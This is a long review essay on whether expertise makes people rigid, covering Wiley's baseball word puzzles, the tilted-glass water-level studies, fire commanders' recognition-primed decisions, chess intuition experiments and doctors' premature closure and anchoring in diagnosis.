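In the experiments in Wiley's (1997) *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, the words appeared one at a time. *Plate* appeared alone for 5 seconds, *broken* joined it for 7.5 seconds, and then the third word appeared and the solver had 30 seconds to answer. A baseball fan therefore had time to settle on *home* before the third word ruled it out. The misleading puzzles resemble one-solution problems because the familiar answer no longer works by the time the solver has to respond.

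### Wiley's experiments

In the first experiment, 24 psychology students each tried ten neutral puzzles, five in which the baseball answer was correct and five in which it was misleading, and then took a 45-question baseball test. Wiley classed the 12 who got at least 15 questions right as high-knowledge. In the second experiment, with 40 paid volunteers, all the baseball puzzles were misleading. Half of the volunteers first did what was presented as a memory task, which exposed them to the wrong answers.

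| Share of puzzles solved | Neutral | Baseball answer correct | Baseball answer misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, low knowledge | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| First experiment, high knowledge | 50% | 38% | 15% |
| Second experiment, low knowledge | 53% | not tested | 46% |
| Second experiment, high knowledge | 64% | not tested | 27% |
| Second experiment, low knowledge, wrong answers planted | 58% | not tested | 32% |
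| Second experiment, high knowledge, wrong answers planted | 58% | not tested | 36% |

The fans did at least as well on neutral puzzles as people who knew little about baseball, so they were not worse at the task in general. They did much worse on misleading puzzles, unless both groups had been primed with the wrong answers. In the first experiment, the fans gave wrong baseball answers to 31% of the misleading puzzles, compared with 11% for the low-knowledge group, though this difference was not statistically significant.

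Seeing the wrong answers in a memory task beforehand hurt the low-knowledge group but not the fans. Wiley's explanation is that the fans were already thinking of the baseball answers, so the task had no further effect on them. The result also means that a few minutes of preparation gave the low-knowledge group roughly the same handicap as the fans.

One result fits Wiley's account poorly. If *plate* makes a fan think of *home*, fans should have an advantage when *home* is correct, but they solved 38% of those puzzles and the low-knowledge group solved 40%. Each person saw only five such puzzles, so the experiment could easily have missed an advantage. Everyone also recognised the baseball terms in a separate test, so the low-knowledge group may have known them well enough to find the answer.

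In the second experiment, Wiley had everyone retry the puzzles either immediately or after ten minutes of other tasks. The low-knowledge group improved more after the break, while the fans improved more without one. She suggests that a break does not help fans because seeing *plate* again brings *home* back to mind. But the difference between fans who retried immediately and those who took a break was largest on the neutral puzzles, which have nothing to do with baseball. Without planted answers, fans solved 56% of the neutral puzzles they had missed if they retried immediately, and 21% after a break. On the misleading puzzles, the figures were 12% and 11%. Each figure comes from only about five people, so the pattern may be due to chance.

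*Expertise as mental set* (1998) reports three experiments with the same kind of puzzle. Summarising this work in *When two heads are better than one expert* (2003), Wiley and Jolly write that warning people not to use their baseball knowledge did not help. They give no figures, so it is hard to say how large a benefit the test could have missed. If the warning really failed, a belief that the experimenter wanted baseball answers does not explain why the fans gave them. The failure would also match Smith and colleagues' finding that people kept copying examples after being told not to.

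Wiley and Jolly then had people solve the puzzles in pairs. Mixed pairs, with one fan and one non-fan, solved about eight of the ten misleading puzzles, while pairs of two fans and pairs of two non-fans solved about six. The mixed pairs' lead over the pairs of fans was not statistically significant. In the mixed pairs, the fans came up with about half of the correct answers. Wiley and Jolly also conclude that mixed pairs did better than the two partners would have done separately, but this comparison is unfair because it uses solution rates from earlier studies, in which people had 30 seconds per puzzle, while the pairs had two minutes.

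None of this shows that experts are rigid in their own field. A person could join the high-knowledge group by answering a third of the baseball questions correctly, and the best score in either experiment was 33 out of 45. Wiley notes that she did not study how experts solve creative problems within their field, and Bilalić and colleagues raise the same objection.

The experiments also provide little evidence about judging solutions. A fan who cannot think of *glass* can see within a second that it fits once somebody suggests it.

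### Waitresses, bartenders and the tilted glass

Water in a tilted glass stays level with the ground, but many adults draw its surface sloping with the glass. In *The Price of Expertise*, Hecht and Proffitt (1995) asked whether people who carry drinks for a living do better.

Researchers tested six groups of 20 people in Munich, including waitresses who served at the Oktoberfest. Each person saw a drawing of a glass tilted by 50 degrees, with a point marked on one side, and drew the surface of the water through that point. A line within 5 degrees of horizontal counted as correct. Of the waitresses and bartenders, 33% drew it correctly, compared with 53% of the housewives and bus drivers. Waitresses with more years in the job made larger errors.

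Hecht and Proffitt proposed that people learn from carrying drinks to watch the liquid in relation to the rim so they don't spill it. Someone who uses the tilted glass as a frame of reference then tends to misperceive what is horizontal. Similarly, people who try to set a rod upright inside a tilted frame in a dark room set it leaning slightly the same way as the frame.

Two years later, Vasta and colleagues reported the opposite. In *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited*, North American bartenders and servers were more accurate than people in other jobs. The researchers matched the groups more closely, but they too had only 20 people in each.

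A much larger study makes it doubtful that there was an effect to explain. For *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026) went back to the Oktoberfest with a preregistered plan, recruiting 407 people in Germany and analysing data from 370 of them. The average error was 9.2 degrees for servers and bartenders and 9.5 degrees for students and bus drivers. Slightly more of the servers and bartenders drew the line correctly (59% against 51%), but neither difference was significant. The study was almost certain to detect an effect as large as the original, and had an 80% chance of detecting one less than half that size.

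| Share who drew the line correctly | 1995 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers (only waitresses in 1995) | 25% of 20 | 65% of 146 |
| Bartenders | 40% of 20 | 43% of 54 |
| Bus drivers | 75% of 20 | 29% of 17 |
| Students | 73% of 40 | 54% of 153 |
| Housewives | 30% of 20 | not tested |

The new comparison group was mostly students, and few bus drivers agreed to take part. This should have made the original result easier to reproduce, because students did well in 1995. The housewives, whom Tenney and colleagues left out, had made errors almost as large as those of the waitresses and bartenders. Servers may have changed in thirty years, or the new sample may have included fewer veterans. Tenney and colleagues also noticed that the servers seemed less worried about spilling than about putting down heavy mugs quickly, which casts doubt on the proposed explanation as well as the result.

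The 1995 finding has long been cited as an example of experience doing harm. According to Tenney and colleagues, many articles cite it without mentioning the contrary study, including Dane's article proposing his theory of cognitive entrenchment. *Expertise as mental set* also uses it as an example. Dane's theory does not depend on the finding about waitresses, but that finding can no longer count as evidence for it.

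In the water-level task, seeing the right answer does not always help people judge correctly. Hecht and Proffitt describe an earlier experiment in which Howard showed people sequences of photographs of level and sloping water and asked whether each looked natural. The viewers made much the same errors as people who have to draw the waterline. Someone who misperceives what is horizontal relies on the same faulty perception when judging an answer as when producing one.

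After the 1995 experiment, the waitresses and bartenders who had made large errors seemed the most surprised by the correct answer, and some people believed it only after a demonstration. This was the experimenters' informal impression, and they knew which group each person was in.

### Feeling like an expert

Feeling like an expert may make people closed-minded, whatever they actually know. Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) call this the earned dogmatism effect in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*. They argue that social norms entitle experts to be dogmatic, so people who see themselves as experts allow themselves to be less open to other views.

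In one of their experiments, described in Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field*, 50 people recruited online took either an easy or a difficult general-knowledge quiz. The easy quiz was meant to make people feel knowledgeable without teaching them anything. Robert Calin-Jageman later ran direct replications and found the effect with some ways of making people feel expert but not with others, so the evidence for the general claim is weaker than its popularity suggests.

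Even a solid effect would not show that expertise makes people rigid. Experts have knowledge as well as the feeling of being an expert, and that knowledge may make them better at recognising a good argument. An attitude towards other people's opinions is also quite different from failing to find a checkmate. The original researchers did not measure whether people went on to seek out other views.

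The claim bears on how experts judge unconventional solutions. Someone who feels entitled to dismiss unfamiliar ideas applies a strict criterion for accepting them, but may still tell good ideas from bad ones when she examines them.

Real experts can also be overconfident. *Expertise as mental set* mentions a 1987 study in which Glenberg and Epstein asked people how well they had understood a text. Physics and music experts understood texts from their own field better than non-experts did, but they overestimated their understanding, while non-experts judged theirs more accurately.

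### Does rigidity rise or fall with expertise?

Within a field, more skilled people miss fewer good solutions, at least when their skill also helps them find the better solution. When their skill only makes the familiar idea more tempting, they can do worse than people who know less. Comparing the studies on four points makes them look less contradictory.

| Study | Is the task in the expert's field? | Does expertise help find the better answer? | Does the familiar idea visibly fail? | Comparison group | Result |
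|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, smothered mate | Yes | Yes | No, it works but takes longer | Weaker experts | Stronger players miss the better move less often |
| Chess, good but second-best move | Yes | Yes | No | Unrated club players | Equal numbers choose the familiar move |
| Bridge, deep rule change | Partly | Partly | Yes, during play | Novices | Experts lose more but still play better |
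| Accountants, new tax rule | Yes | Partly | No | Novices | Experts do worse |
| Baseball word puzzles | No | No | Yes, at the third word | People who know less baseball | Fans do worse |
| Water level | No | Unclear | No | People in other jobs and students | No reliable difference |

The second point probably best explains the conflict. Whether someone finds the better answer depends partly on how easily it comes to mind compared with the familiar one. Years of chess make a player quicker to see the smothered mate and better at seeing other mates. Years of watching baseball strengthen the link between *plate* and *home* but not the link between *plate* and *glass*. The same mechanism can therefore make chess masters look flexible and baseball fans look rigid.

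This also fits Crooks and McNeil's finding that flexibility fell as people practised more water-jar problems, because the practice strengthened only the long method. Yuan and colleagues found tentative evidence that strongly linked answers held up better against repeated preparation, which also fits.

The explanation was proposed after the results were known, so it needs a separate test. Researchers could give baseball fans puzzles in which a common baseball term comes to mind first but the correct answer comes from a less common one. If the explanation is right, the keenest fans should do better than casual fans on these puzzles and worse on puzzles whose answers are unrelated to baseball.

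The choice of comparison group matters because a novice may not know the familiar solution well enough to be misled by it. A Candidate Master knows the smothered mate as well as an International Master does, but is less skilled at finding alternatives. Comparing experts with novices will therefore tend to make expertise look harmful, while comparing them with slightly weaker experts will tend to make it look protective. Both could be true if people become easier to mislead as they learn the standard methods and harder as they learn the alternatives. No study described here follows people through that whole range with a problem that all of them could solve if the familiar idea were absent.

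Some of the evidence that novices outperform experts does not concern rigidity. *Expertise as mental set* lists studies in which baseball experts were worse than novices at recognising the exact sentences of a story, and expert programmers were worse at recognising programs they had analysed. These experts remembered the meaning but not the wording, and the meaning is usually more useful. Wiley also cites a study by Isenberg, in which experienced managers used less of the available information and often jumped to solutions before they had seen the whole problem. This indicates rigidity only if the information they skipped would have changed their answer.

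Seeing that a familiar idea fails helps explain why the bridge experts recovered, and why the chess players dropped a familiar move once they saw that it was a blunder. But the baseball fans could also see that *home* did not go with *shot*, and they still had trouble finding *glass*. Rejecting an idea evidently does not stop it from coming back or produce a better one. The fans had only 30 seconds, and they might have caught up with more time.

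The four points also do not fully explain the tie in Sheridan and Reingold's chess study, where expertise should have helped. That tie is weak evidence, though, because it comes from small groups tested on a single position.

The accountants are the hardest case to explain. Nobody told them that their answers were wrong, which may be why they kept to the familiar treatment. But they had just read the new rule, so the familiar treatment coming to mind first explains only part of their failure. They may have taken the rule for a minor exception to what they already knew, or trusted their experience over the text.

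## Fire commanders and the conditions for reliable intuition

The accountants seem to have gone wrong by relying on what they already knew, but fire commanders often have to do so because a building may collapse before they can list their options. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein set out to learn how these commanders decide so quickly.

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult or unusual incidents, most of them fires. The researchers reconstructed each incident and looked for points at which the officer could have acted differently. They found 156, and estimated that the officers had taken less than a minute to decide at 78% of them.

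At 127 of these points, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and responded in the usual way. Officers compared options at only 18 points and had to devise something new at 11. They rarely thought of themselves as making decisions, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest what else they could have done.

### Recognition-primed decisions

The researchers had expected commanders to weigh up two options, but one was usually enough, according to Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Klein called the process recognition-primed decision making. It has roughly four steps:

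1. The commander recognises what kind of situation she is facing.
2. A course of action that suits it comes to mind.
3. She imagines carrying it out, to see whether it would work here.
4. If it would, she acts. If it has a flaw, she tries to correct it, and if she can't, she moves on to the next most plausible option.

One of the incidents was a fire at a chemical plant. Foam is normally the best way to smother a chemical fire, but nearby tanks were in danger of exploding and needed water to cool them. Using both at once would have diluted the foam. The commander cooled the tanks first, judged from the steam and heat waves when they were safe, and then switched to foam.

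In another incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house grew very hot and very quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the source was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally would.

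The process resembles Bilalić and colleagues' account of chess, in which memory supplies a first solution and a short search follows. But a commander whose first idea seems workable doesn't search any further. This makes sense while a fire is spreading, though a better idea may never come to mind. Imagining the plan lets the commander check whether it will work, but not whether a better one exists. We can't tell from the interviews how often the officers missed something better, because researchers can't remove the familiar solution from a real fire, as they can from a chess problem, and see whether officers then find a better one.

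They also can't show how good the decisions were, because Klein and colleagues studied how the officers decided, not whether they decided correctly. The researchers relied on the officers' memories, and four of the incidents were more than five years old. To avoid leading the officers towards the answer the study found, the researchers asked about deliberate comparisons first and about other ways of deciding only afterwards.

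Firefighters may rely less on recognition when a fire is unfamiliar. One fire at an oil pumping station burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with. They relied on recognition at 10 of 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents, and eventually brought in consultants. But they also had far more time and usually decided in groups, so unfamiliarity may not be the only reason they deliberated more.

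### A critic and a defender of intuition

Klein's co-author in 2009, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment. As a young man he had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and he felt just as sure after learning from the training school's results that his assessments were almost worthless.

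The two men expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back stored information that provides the answer. From this they derive two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must offer stable cues to what is going on or what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

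Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock pickers have no such cues to learn, because a share's price should already reflect any public information about the company's prospects.

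The cues don't have to be infallible. A skilled poker player loses many hands, but the game is regular enough for her to learn which bets are favourable. Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has this kind of skill. Kahneman and Klein argue that it often reflects how well the available information fits together, even when that information is flimsy.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment wicked when this happens and kind when feedback is accurate and plentiful. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and many of them then fell ill, which seemed to confirm his predictions.

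### Comparing professions

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed evidence on how well experienced people perform in different occupations.

| Performance | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
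| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau found that the features separating good performers from poor ones included predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback, which fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions. He also found that experts did better when the thing they were judging stayed the same, as a soil sample does, rather than changing, as a fire does.

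The comparison is suggestive, but Shanteau already knew which occupations did well when he looked for an explanation. Calling an environment unpredictable because experts have failed in it also risks arguing in a circle. Kahneman and Klein come close to this when they discuss the political scientist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. They take the experts' consistent failure as a sign that the task is impossible.

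One way to avoid this circularity is to test whether a statistical formula can predict the outcome from the same information. If it can, the cues exist, even if people have not learned to use them. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared formulas with human judges. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the humans did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein think the formulas did better mainly because they used weak cues consistently, while people find such cues hard to detect and apply them inconsistently.

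Kahneman and Klein consider firefighting a fairly predictable field. But they write that researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by peers' opinions, and Burgman and colleagues found that these opinions were a poor guide to how accurately experts answer factual questions. Fire commanders' feedback is also incomplete, because they can see whether a fire goes out but not whether another plan would have put it out sooner. They may therefore become very good at choosing plans that work without learning what they have overlooked.

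### Opposite predictions for the same fire

Even in a predictable field, experts may not apply what they know consistently. Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked experts to predict how bushfires would spread, which depends on complex but well-understood physics. The experts were usually accurate, but they made large errors when the two main factors opposed each other, as when one pushes a fire uphill and the other pushes it downhill.

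In a second experiment, the researchers presented fires under identical physical conditions in two contexts, both relevant to the experts' work. The experts made opposite predictions in the two contexts, repeating their earlier errors in one and predicting correctly in the other. The novices' predictions did not depend on the context in this way.

Like the one-solution problem in the chess experiments, the correct predictions show that the experts had the knowledge they needed and failed to use it. The cause may be different, though, because nothing in the experiment shows that a familiar answer came to mind first and blocked a better one. Lewandowsky and Kirsner suggest that an expert's knowledge can consist of separate parts, some of which contradict each other, and that the context determines which part she uses.

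For example, a firefighter might deal both with wildfires that she wants to stop and with fires that crews light to burn away fuel. She could learn a different rule of thumb from each kind of fire, although the same physics governs both. As long as each rule usually worked where she had learned it, feedback would give her little reason to notice that the two rules conflict.

The experts in this study predicted what a fire would do, so the results bear directly on judgment, unlike most research on mental set. The results suggest that a good record in a field may not carry over even to a problem with the same physical facts, if the way it is presented brings the wrong knowledge to mind.

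### First impressions in chess

Chess meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions unusually well, so strong players' first impressions should be good. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) tested this with 63 players, including eight of the 39 people in the world then rated above 2700 Elo.

The players saw 56 positions from recent professional games for five seconds each. They then rated each position on a seven-step scale, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. The researchers counted how many steps each rating was from the rating given by a strong chess program.

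| Group | Elo rating | Players | Average error in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate Masters | 2000–2199 | 14 | 1.58 |
| Masters | 2200–2399 | 15 | 1.52 |
| International players | 2400–2599 | 17 | 1.39 |
| World-class players | 2600 and above | 17 | 1.17 |

Elo rating accounted for 44% of the variation in error between players. Stronger players did not take longer to answer, so extra thinking time can't explain their advantage.

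The errors are still large. Because the program's ratings were spread evenly over the seven steps, someone who called every position equal would have been wrong by an average of 1.71 steps. The Candidate Masters did only slightly better, and even the world-class players were off by more than one step on average. Five seconds was evidently long enough for differences in skill to show, but too short for players to assess a position reliably.

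Players' average error was 1.50 steps on complex positions and 1.31 on simple ones. Their errors were also larger when one side was far ahead. Chassy and colleagues suggest that players meet such positions less often and know less about them. A simpler explanation is that an unsure player tends to choose a rating near the middle of the scale, which produces larger errors when the right answer is at one end.

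This experiment tested judgment, since nobody had to find a move. But the researchers chose the kind of position that players meet in normal games. The results show that skill improves quick judgments of familiar positions, but not whether it helps as much with positions that look strange to a professional.

According to the "take-the-first" theory, experienced people do well to think of only a few options and choose the first. In Medvegy and colleagues' 2022 study of 34 chess players, some of them grandmasters, the first move a player thought of tended to be better than the second, and the second better than the third.

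Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the study with 92 players whose average rating was below 2000. Each player saw four positions and had 15 seconds to choose a move, then 45 seconds to list other candidates and four minutes to make a final choice.

The players listed an average of 2.2 moves and chose the first one in only 37% of cases. Experts' ratings of first and later moves did not differ significantly. Raab and colleagues conclude that taking the first option becomes reliable only at higher levels of skill.

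That is plausible, but the comparison relies on two separate samples and the same four positions. The absence of a significant difference also doesn't prove that first ideas were no better than later ones. Raab and colleagues also say that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, but this is hard to reconcile with their own averages. On a scale where the best move scored 5, players' moves averaged 2.3 under time pressure and 2.9 without it.

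A player's first idea can also be better than her second without being the best move. Even the Grandmasters in Bilalić and colleagues' first experiment thought of the longer mate first. Trusting their first ideas could work for them in most games and still fail in a position like that one.

### Solutions that nobody has tried

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to particular kinds of judgment, so an expert may meet them in one part of her work and not in another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. For example, auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. An expert may not notice when she has moved from a task she is skilled at to one she isn't.

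Unconventional solutions may create the same problem. Experts may have had prompt feedback on their field's usual solutions but none on a kind they have never used, whether it comes from a machine, a newcomer or another profession. This is an inference from the theory, and none of these studies tested it.

Experts may also get lopsided feedback on the unconventional solutions they do encounter. They will often see a bad idea fail if they adopt it, but they seldom learn that a good idea they rejected would have worked. An expert could therefore reject good ideas for years and, like the typhoid doctor, see no reason to doubt her judgment.

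The lack of feedback should matter less when an expert can check a solution step by step. Kahneman and Klein write that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw chess patterns that other grandmasters missed, but that weaker players could see the two champions were right when someone explained the idea step by step. They cite no experiment for this. Some of an expert's knowledge should also carry over to an unfamiliar solution. An engineer who has never seen a certain type of bridge still knows how steel behaves under load.

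Without feedback, experts should be less sensitive to the difference between good and bad solutions, because they have not learned which cues to use. But their criterion for accepting a solution could be either strict or lenient, so the theory also does not imply that they will reject too many unconventional solutions.

Experts may at least notice when a case is unusual. Kahneman and Klein regard this ability as a mark of real expertise, and the officer who pulled his crew out of the burning house had it. An expert who notices that a solution is unusual can slow down and check it. But she may treat its strangeness as evidence that it is wrong, and she cannot tell from how confident she feels whether she is right.

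Researchers could test the inference by having specialists judge a long series of unconventional solutions and telling half of the specialists, after each judgment, whether the solution was correct. If lack of feedback is the problem, those specialists should become better than the rest at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. If they only accept more solutions, correct and incorrect alike, the feedback will have changed their criterion but not their sensitivity.

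## Doctors who settle on a diagnosis too early

Like a fire commander, a doctor often starts from recognition. A patient's symptoms bring a familiar illness to mind, and if it seems to fit, the doctor treats it. Accepting the diagnosis before adequately checking it against the alternatives is an error called premature closure. Diagnostic momentum is a different problem, in which a provisional diagnosis passes from one clinician to the next and comes to be treated as fact.

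### From the emergency department to the ward

*An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) reviews a case in which both happened. The woman came to an emergency department with a cough and shortness of breath that had worsened over two months. She spoke only Spanish, so her son answered the questions, without an interpreter. He had noticed that she was losing weight, but he didn't know what she took for her rheumatoid arthritis.

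The patient's lungs crackled, a blood test showed a raised level of a hormone linked to heart strain, and a trainee radiologist thought her chest X-ray showed congested blood vessels. These findings suggested heart failure, though her weight loss did not. The emergency doctor ordered a drug to drain excess fluid and told the night doctor that the patient's heart failure had got worse. This was premature closure, because nobody had confirmed that she had heart failure.

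The diagnosis then gained momentum as it passed between doctors. The night doctor had six other admissions and couldn't ask the emergency doctor, whose shift had ended. The patient's problem list now included heart failure with no alternatives, and the notes described the blood test and X-ray as confirming it. The ward team adopted the diagnosis the next morning. On the third day, two junior doctors suggested a lung disease instead, after reading the senior radiologist's report, which mentioned faint, scattered opacities. The physician in charge dismissed the idea, and they did not raise it again.

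A day later, the team learned that the patient had been taking infliximab, an arthritis drug that suppresses the immune system. A heart ultrasound, which had been lost in a queue since the first day, was normal. She had tuberculosis throughout her lungs and died about two weeks after starting treatment for it.

The emergency doctor failed to find the answer, apparently because tuberculosis never came to mind. The physician in charge heard a better idea but misjudged it and rejected it. The night doctor trusted a colleague, which is usually sensible. But as more doctors accepted the diagnosis, it may have looked better supported than it was, because none of them had reached it independently.

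Mull and colleagues also blame the missing interpreter and the lost ultrasound. With an interpreter or the ultrasound, the same doctors might have found the right diagnosis sooner.

### A hundred errors, examined afterwards

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined how often such causes contribute. The researchers collected 100 diagnostic errors from voluntary reports, hospitals' quality checks, and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety of the errors involved injury, including 33 deaths. For each case, the researchers read the records, interviewed the clinicians if they could, and listed everything that had contributed to the error.

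They sorted the causes into "no fault", system-related and cognitive. As *Diagnostic errors by medical students* explains, they divided the cognitive causes into faulty knowledge, faulty information gathering and faulty synthesis, which covers how a doctor interprets the information and checks the conclusion.

Of the 100 cases, seven involved only no-fault causes. In the other 93, the researchers counted 548 contributing factors, or nearly six per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 cases and system-related factors to 65, so 46 cases must have involved both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while faulty knowledge was uncommon. With so many causes per case, though, premature closure could have been the most common without being present in most of the errors.

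The researchers also knew that every diagnosis in their collection had been wrong. Such knowledge can distort studies of diagnostic error, according to a commentary published by AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research. Premature closure is especially easy to see in hindsight, because anyone who accepts a wrong diagnosis has stopped before reaching the right one. To judge whether a doctor stopped too early, researchers would also need to study doctors who stopped just as early and were right, but a collection of errors excludes them.

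In 2017, Laura Zwaan and colleagues tested the effect of hindsight by asking physicians with an interest in diagnostic error to look for biases in written cases. The physicians reported about twice as many biases when a case's ending implied that the diagnosis had been wrong, and they often disagreed about which biases were present.

A recent Swiss study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewed hospital admissions in random order rather than relying on errors that somebody chose to report. The reviewers continued until they had found about 50 patients with a diagnostic error. They found 52 among 347 patients, a rate of 15%. In 40 of the 52 cases, the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis. Those 40 cases could include both doctors who stopped thinking too soon and doctors who would never have thought of the right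 illness, so settling too early may be less common than the figure suggests.

### "Heart failure" in a triage note

A better test compares patients whose doctors received an early label with similar patients whose doctors did not, regardless of how their cases turned out. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, did this with records of 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals. Anchoring means relying too heavily on one piece of information, often the first, and adjusting too little to later information.

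All the patients already had a diagnosis of heart failure and had come in short of breath. Heart failure can cause this, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Before the doctor saw the patient, a nurse wrote down the reason for the visit. In 4.1% of visits, the nurse mentioned heart failure as well as the symptom.

| After adjusting for differences between patients | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not mention it |
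|---|---|---|
| Doctors tested for an embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time until that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Doctors ordered a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including in the emergency department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last two rows suggest that the note delayed the diagnosis for patients who had an embolism, and that it did not identify patients with a lower risk of one.

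Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure tended to have had it longer and to have fewer risk factors for an embolism than the other patients. Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences and compared visits to the same doctor. But a nurse might have known that a patient kept coming back with heart failure, or the patient might have told both the nurse and the doctor that heart failure was to blame. In the second case, the patient's account could have influenced the doctor more than the note did.

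The evidence for less testing is much stronger than the evidence for delayed diagnosis. About 4,400 notes mentioned heart failure. Before adjustment, doctors diagnosed an embolism in the emergency department in 0.05% of these visits, or about two patients. At the other group's rate, there would have been about 11. About 230 fewer patients had a test for embolism than at the other group's rate.

The result resembles the chess players' eye movements, because the doctors gathered less evidence about alternatives to the familiar idea. But that idea came from a note, not from the doctor's own memory, and the records can't show what she was thinking. She may never have thought of an embolism, or may have considered it and decided a test wasn't worthwhile.

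The note also explains only a small part of the problem. Even when the note did not mention heart failure, emergency doctors diagnosed only about a fifth of the embolisms found within 30 days of the visit, though some of those clots may have formed afterward.

### Playing down the rival diagnosis

A doctor can also misread evidence she already has. In Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues' (2012) *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, 102 doctors read three cases, each with two possible diagnoses, such as diabetes or depression for a patient with tiredness. Each case began with facts that favoured one diagnosis and continued with facts that favoured neither. The doctors rated which diagnosis each new fact supported. Another 36 doctors rated the same facts in a random order, without a developing case to influence them.

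The doctors who followed a case interpreted neutral facts as support for the diagnosis they favoured early on, especially when they were already confident in it. The last case ended with facts that favoured the other diagnosis. Kostopoulou and colleagues report that 56% of the doctors who had initially leaned towards the intended diagnosis still preferred it.

Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians’ diagnostic judgments*, repeated the experiment, except that their doctors rated separately how strongly each fact supported each diagnosis. On average, the doctors did not significantly overrate the support for their favourite, but they underrated the support for its rival by almost one point on an 11-point scale. A second study compared 85 doctors' ratings with their own ratings of the same facts a month earlier or later, and found almost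 the same result.

Some of this may be sound medicine, because a symptom can mean something different when the patient also has three signs of depression. When doctors made the comparison ratings, they knew almost nothing about the patient.

On balance, the most recent facts also influenced the doctors in the 2014 studies more than the first ones did, which is the opposite of premature closure. In the last case, all the doctors had seen the same facts by the end, and the researchers had chosen at random which diagnosis came first. If the order had made no difference, the early diagnosis and its rival should have ended up about equally popular. In the first study, 33% of the doctors ended up preferring the early diagnosis and 54% preferred the rival. In the second, the figures were 35% and 54%.

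The 2012 result may have differed because those doctors marked each fact on a single scale running from one diagnosis to the other. The later doctors had to rate the rival diagnosis on its own scale, which may have made them take it more seriously. The studies used different doctors, so this is only a guess.

In all these experiments, the doctors could see both diagnoses on the page, so they did not have to think of the rival themselves. Their bias was in how they judged the evidence for it. A specialist assessing an unconventional solution could make the same mistake, undervaluing the evidence for it without exaggerating the merits of the usual one.

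In an earlier experiment, doctors had to think of the diagnoses themselves. For *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009) gave 84 family doctors a case with signs of both a heart problem and a muscle or bone problem. The doctors needed to consider a heart problem because it could have been fatal, but 47 of them gave only a muscle or bone diagnosis.

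### When a colleague suggests the answer

A family doctor who sends a patient to hospital often names a suspected illness in the referral letter. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) tested how this affects diagnosis by giving medical interns six letters. Two suggested the right diagnosis, two suggested a plausible wrong one, and two only described the main complaint.

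| Average result | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Number of alternative diagnoses listed | 1.85 | 1.52 | 1.42 |

The suggestions had no significant effect on accuracy, confidence or the time the interns took, but they reduced the number of alternatives the interns listed. This could reflect narrower thinking, or some interns may not have bothered to write down an illness that the letter already mentioned. The main analysis included 39 interns, each with only two cases of each kind, so the study could have missed a modest effect on accuracy.

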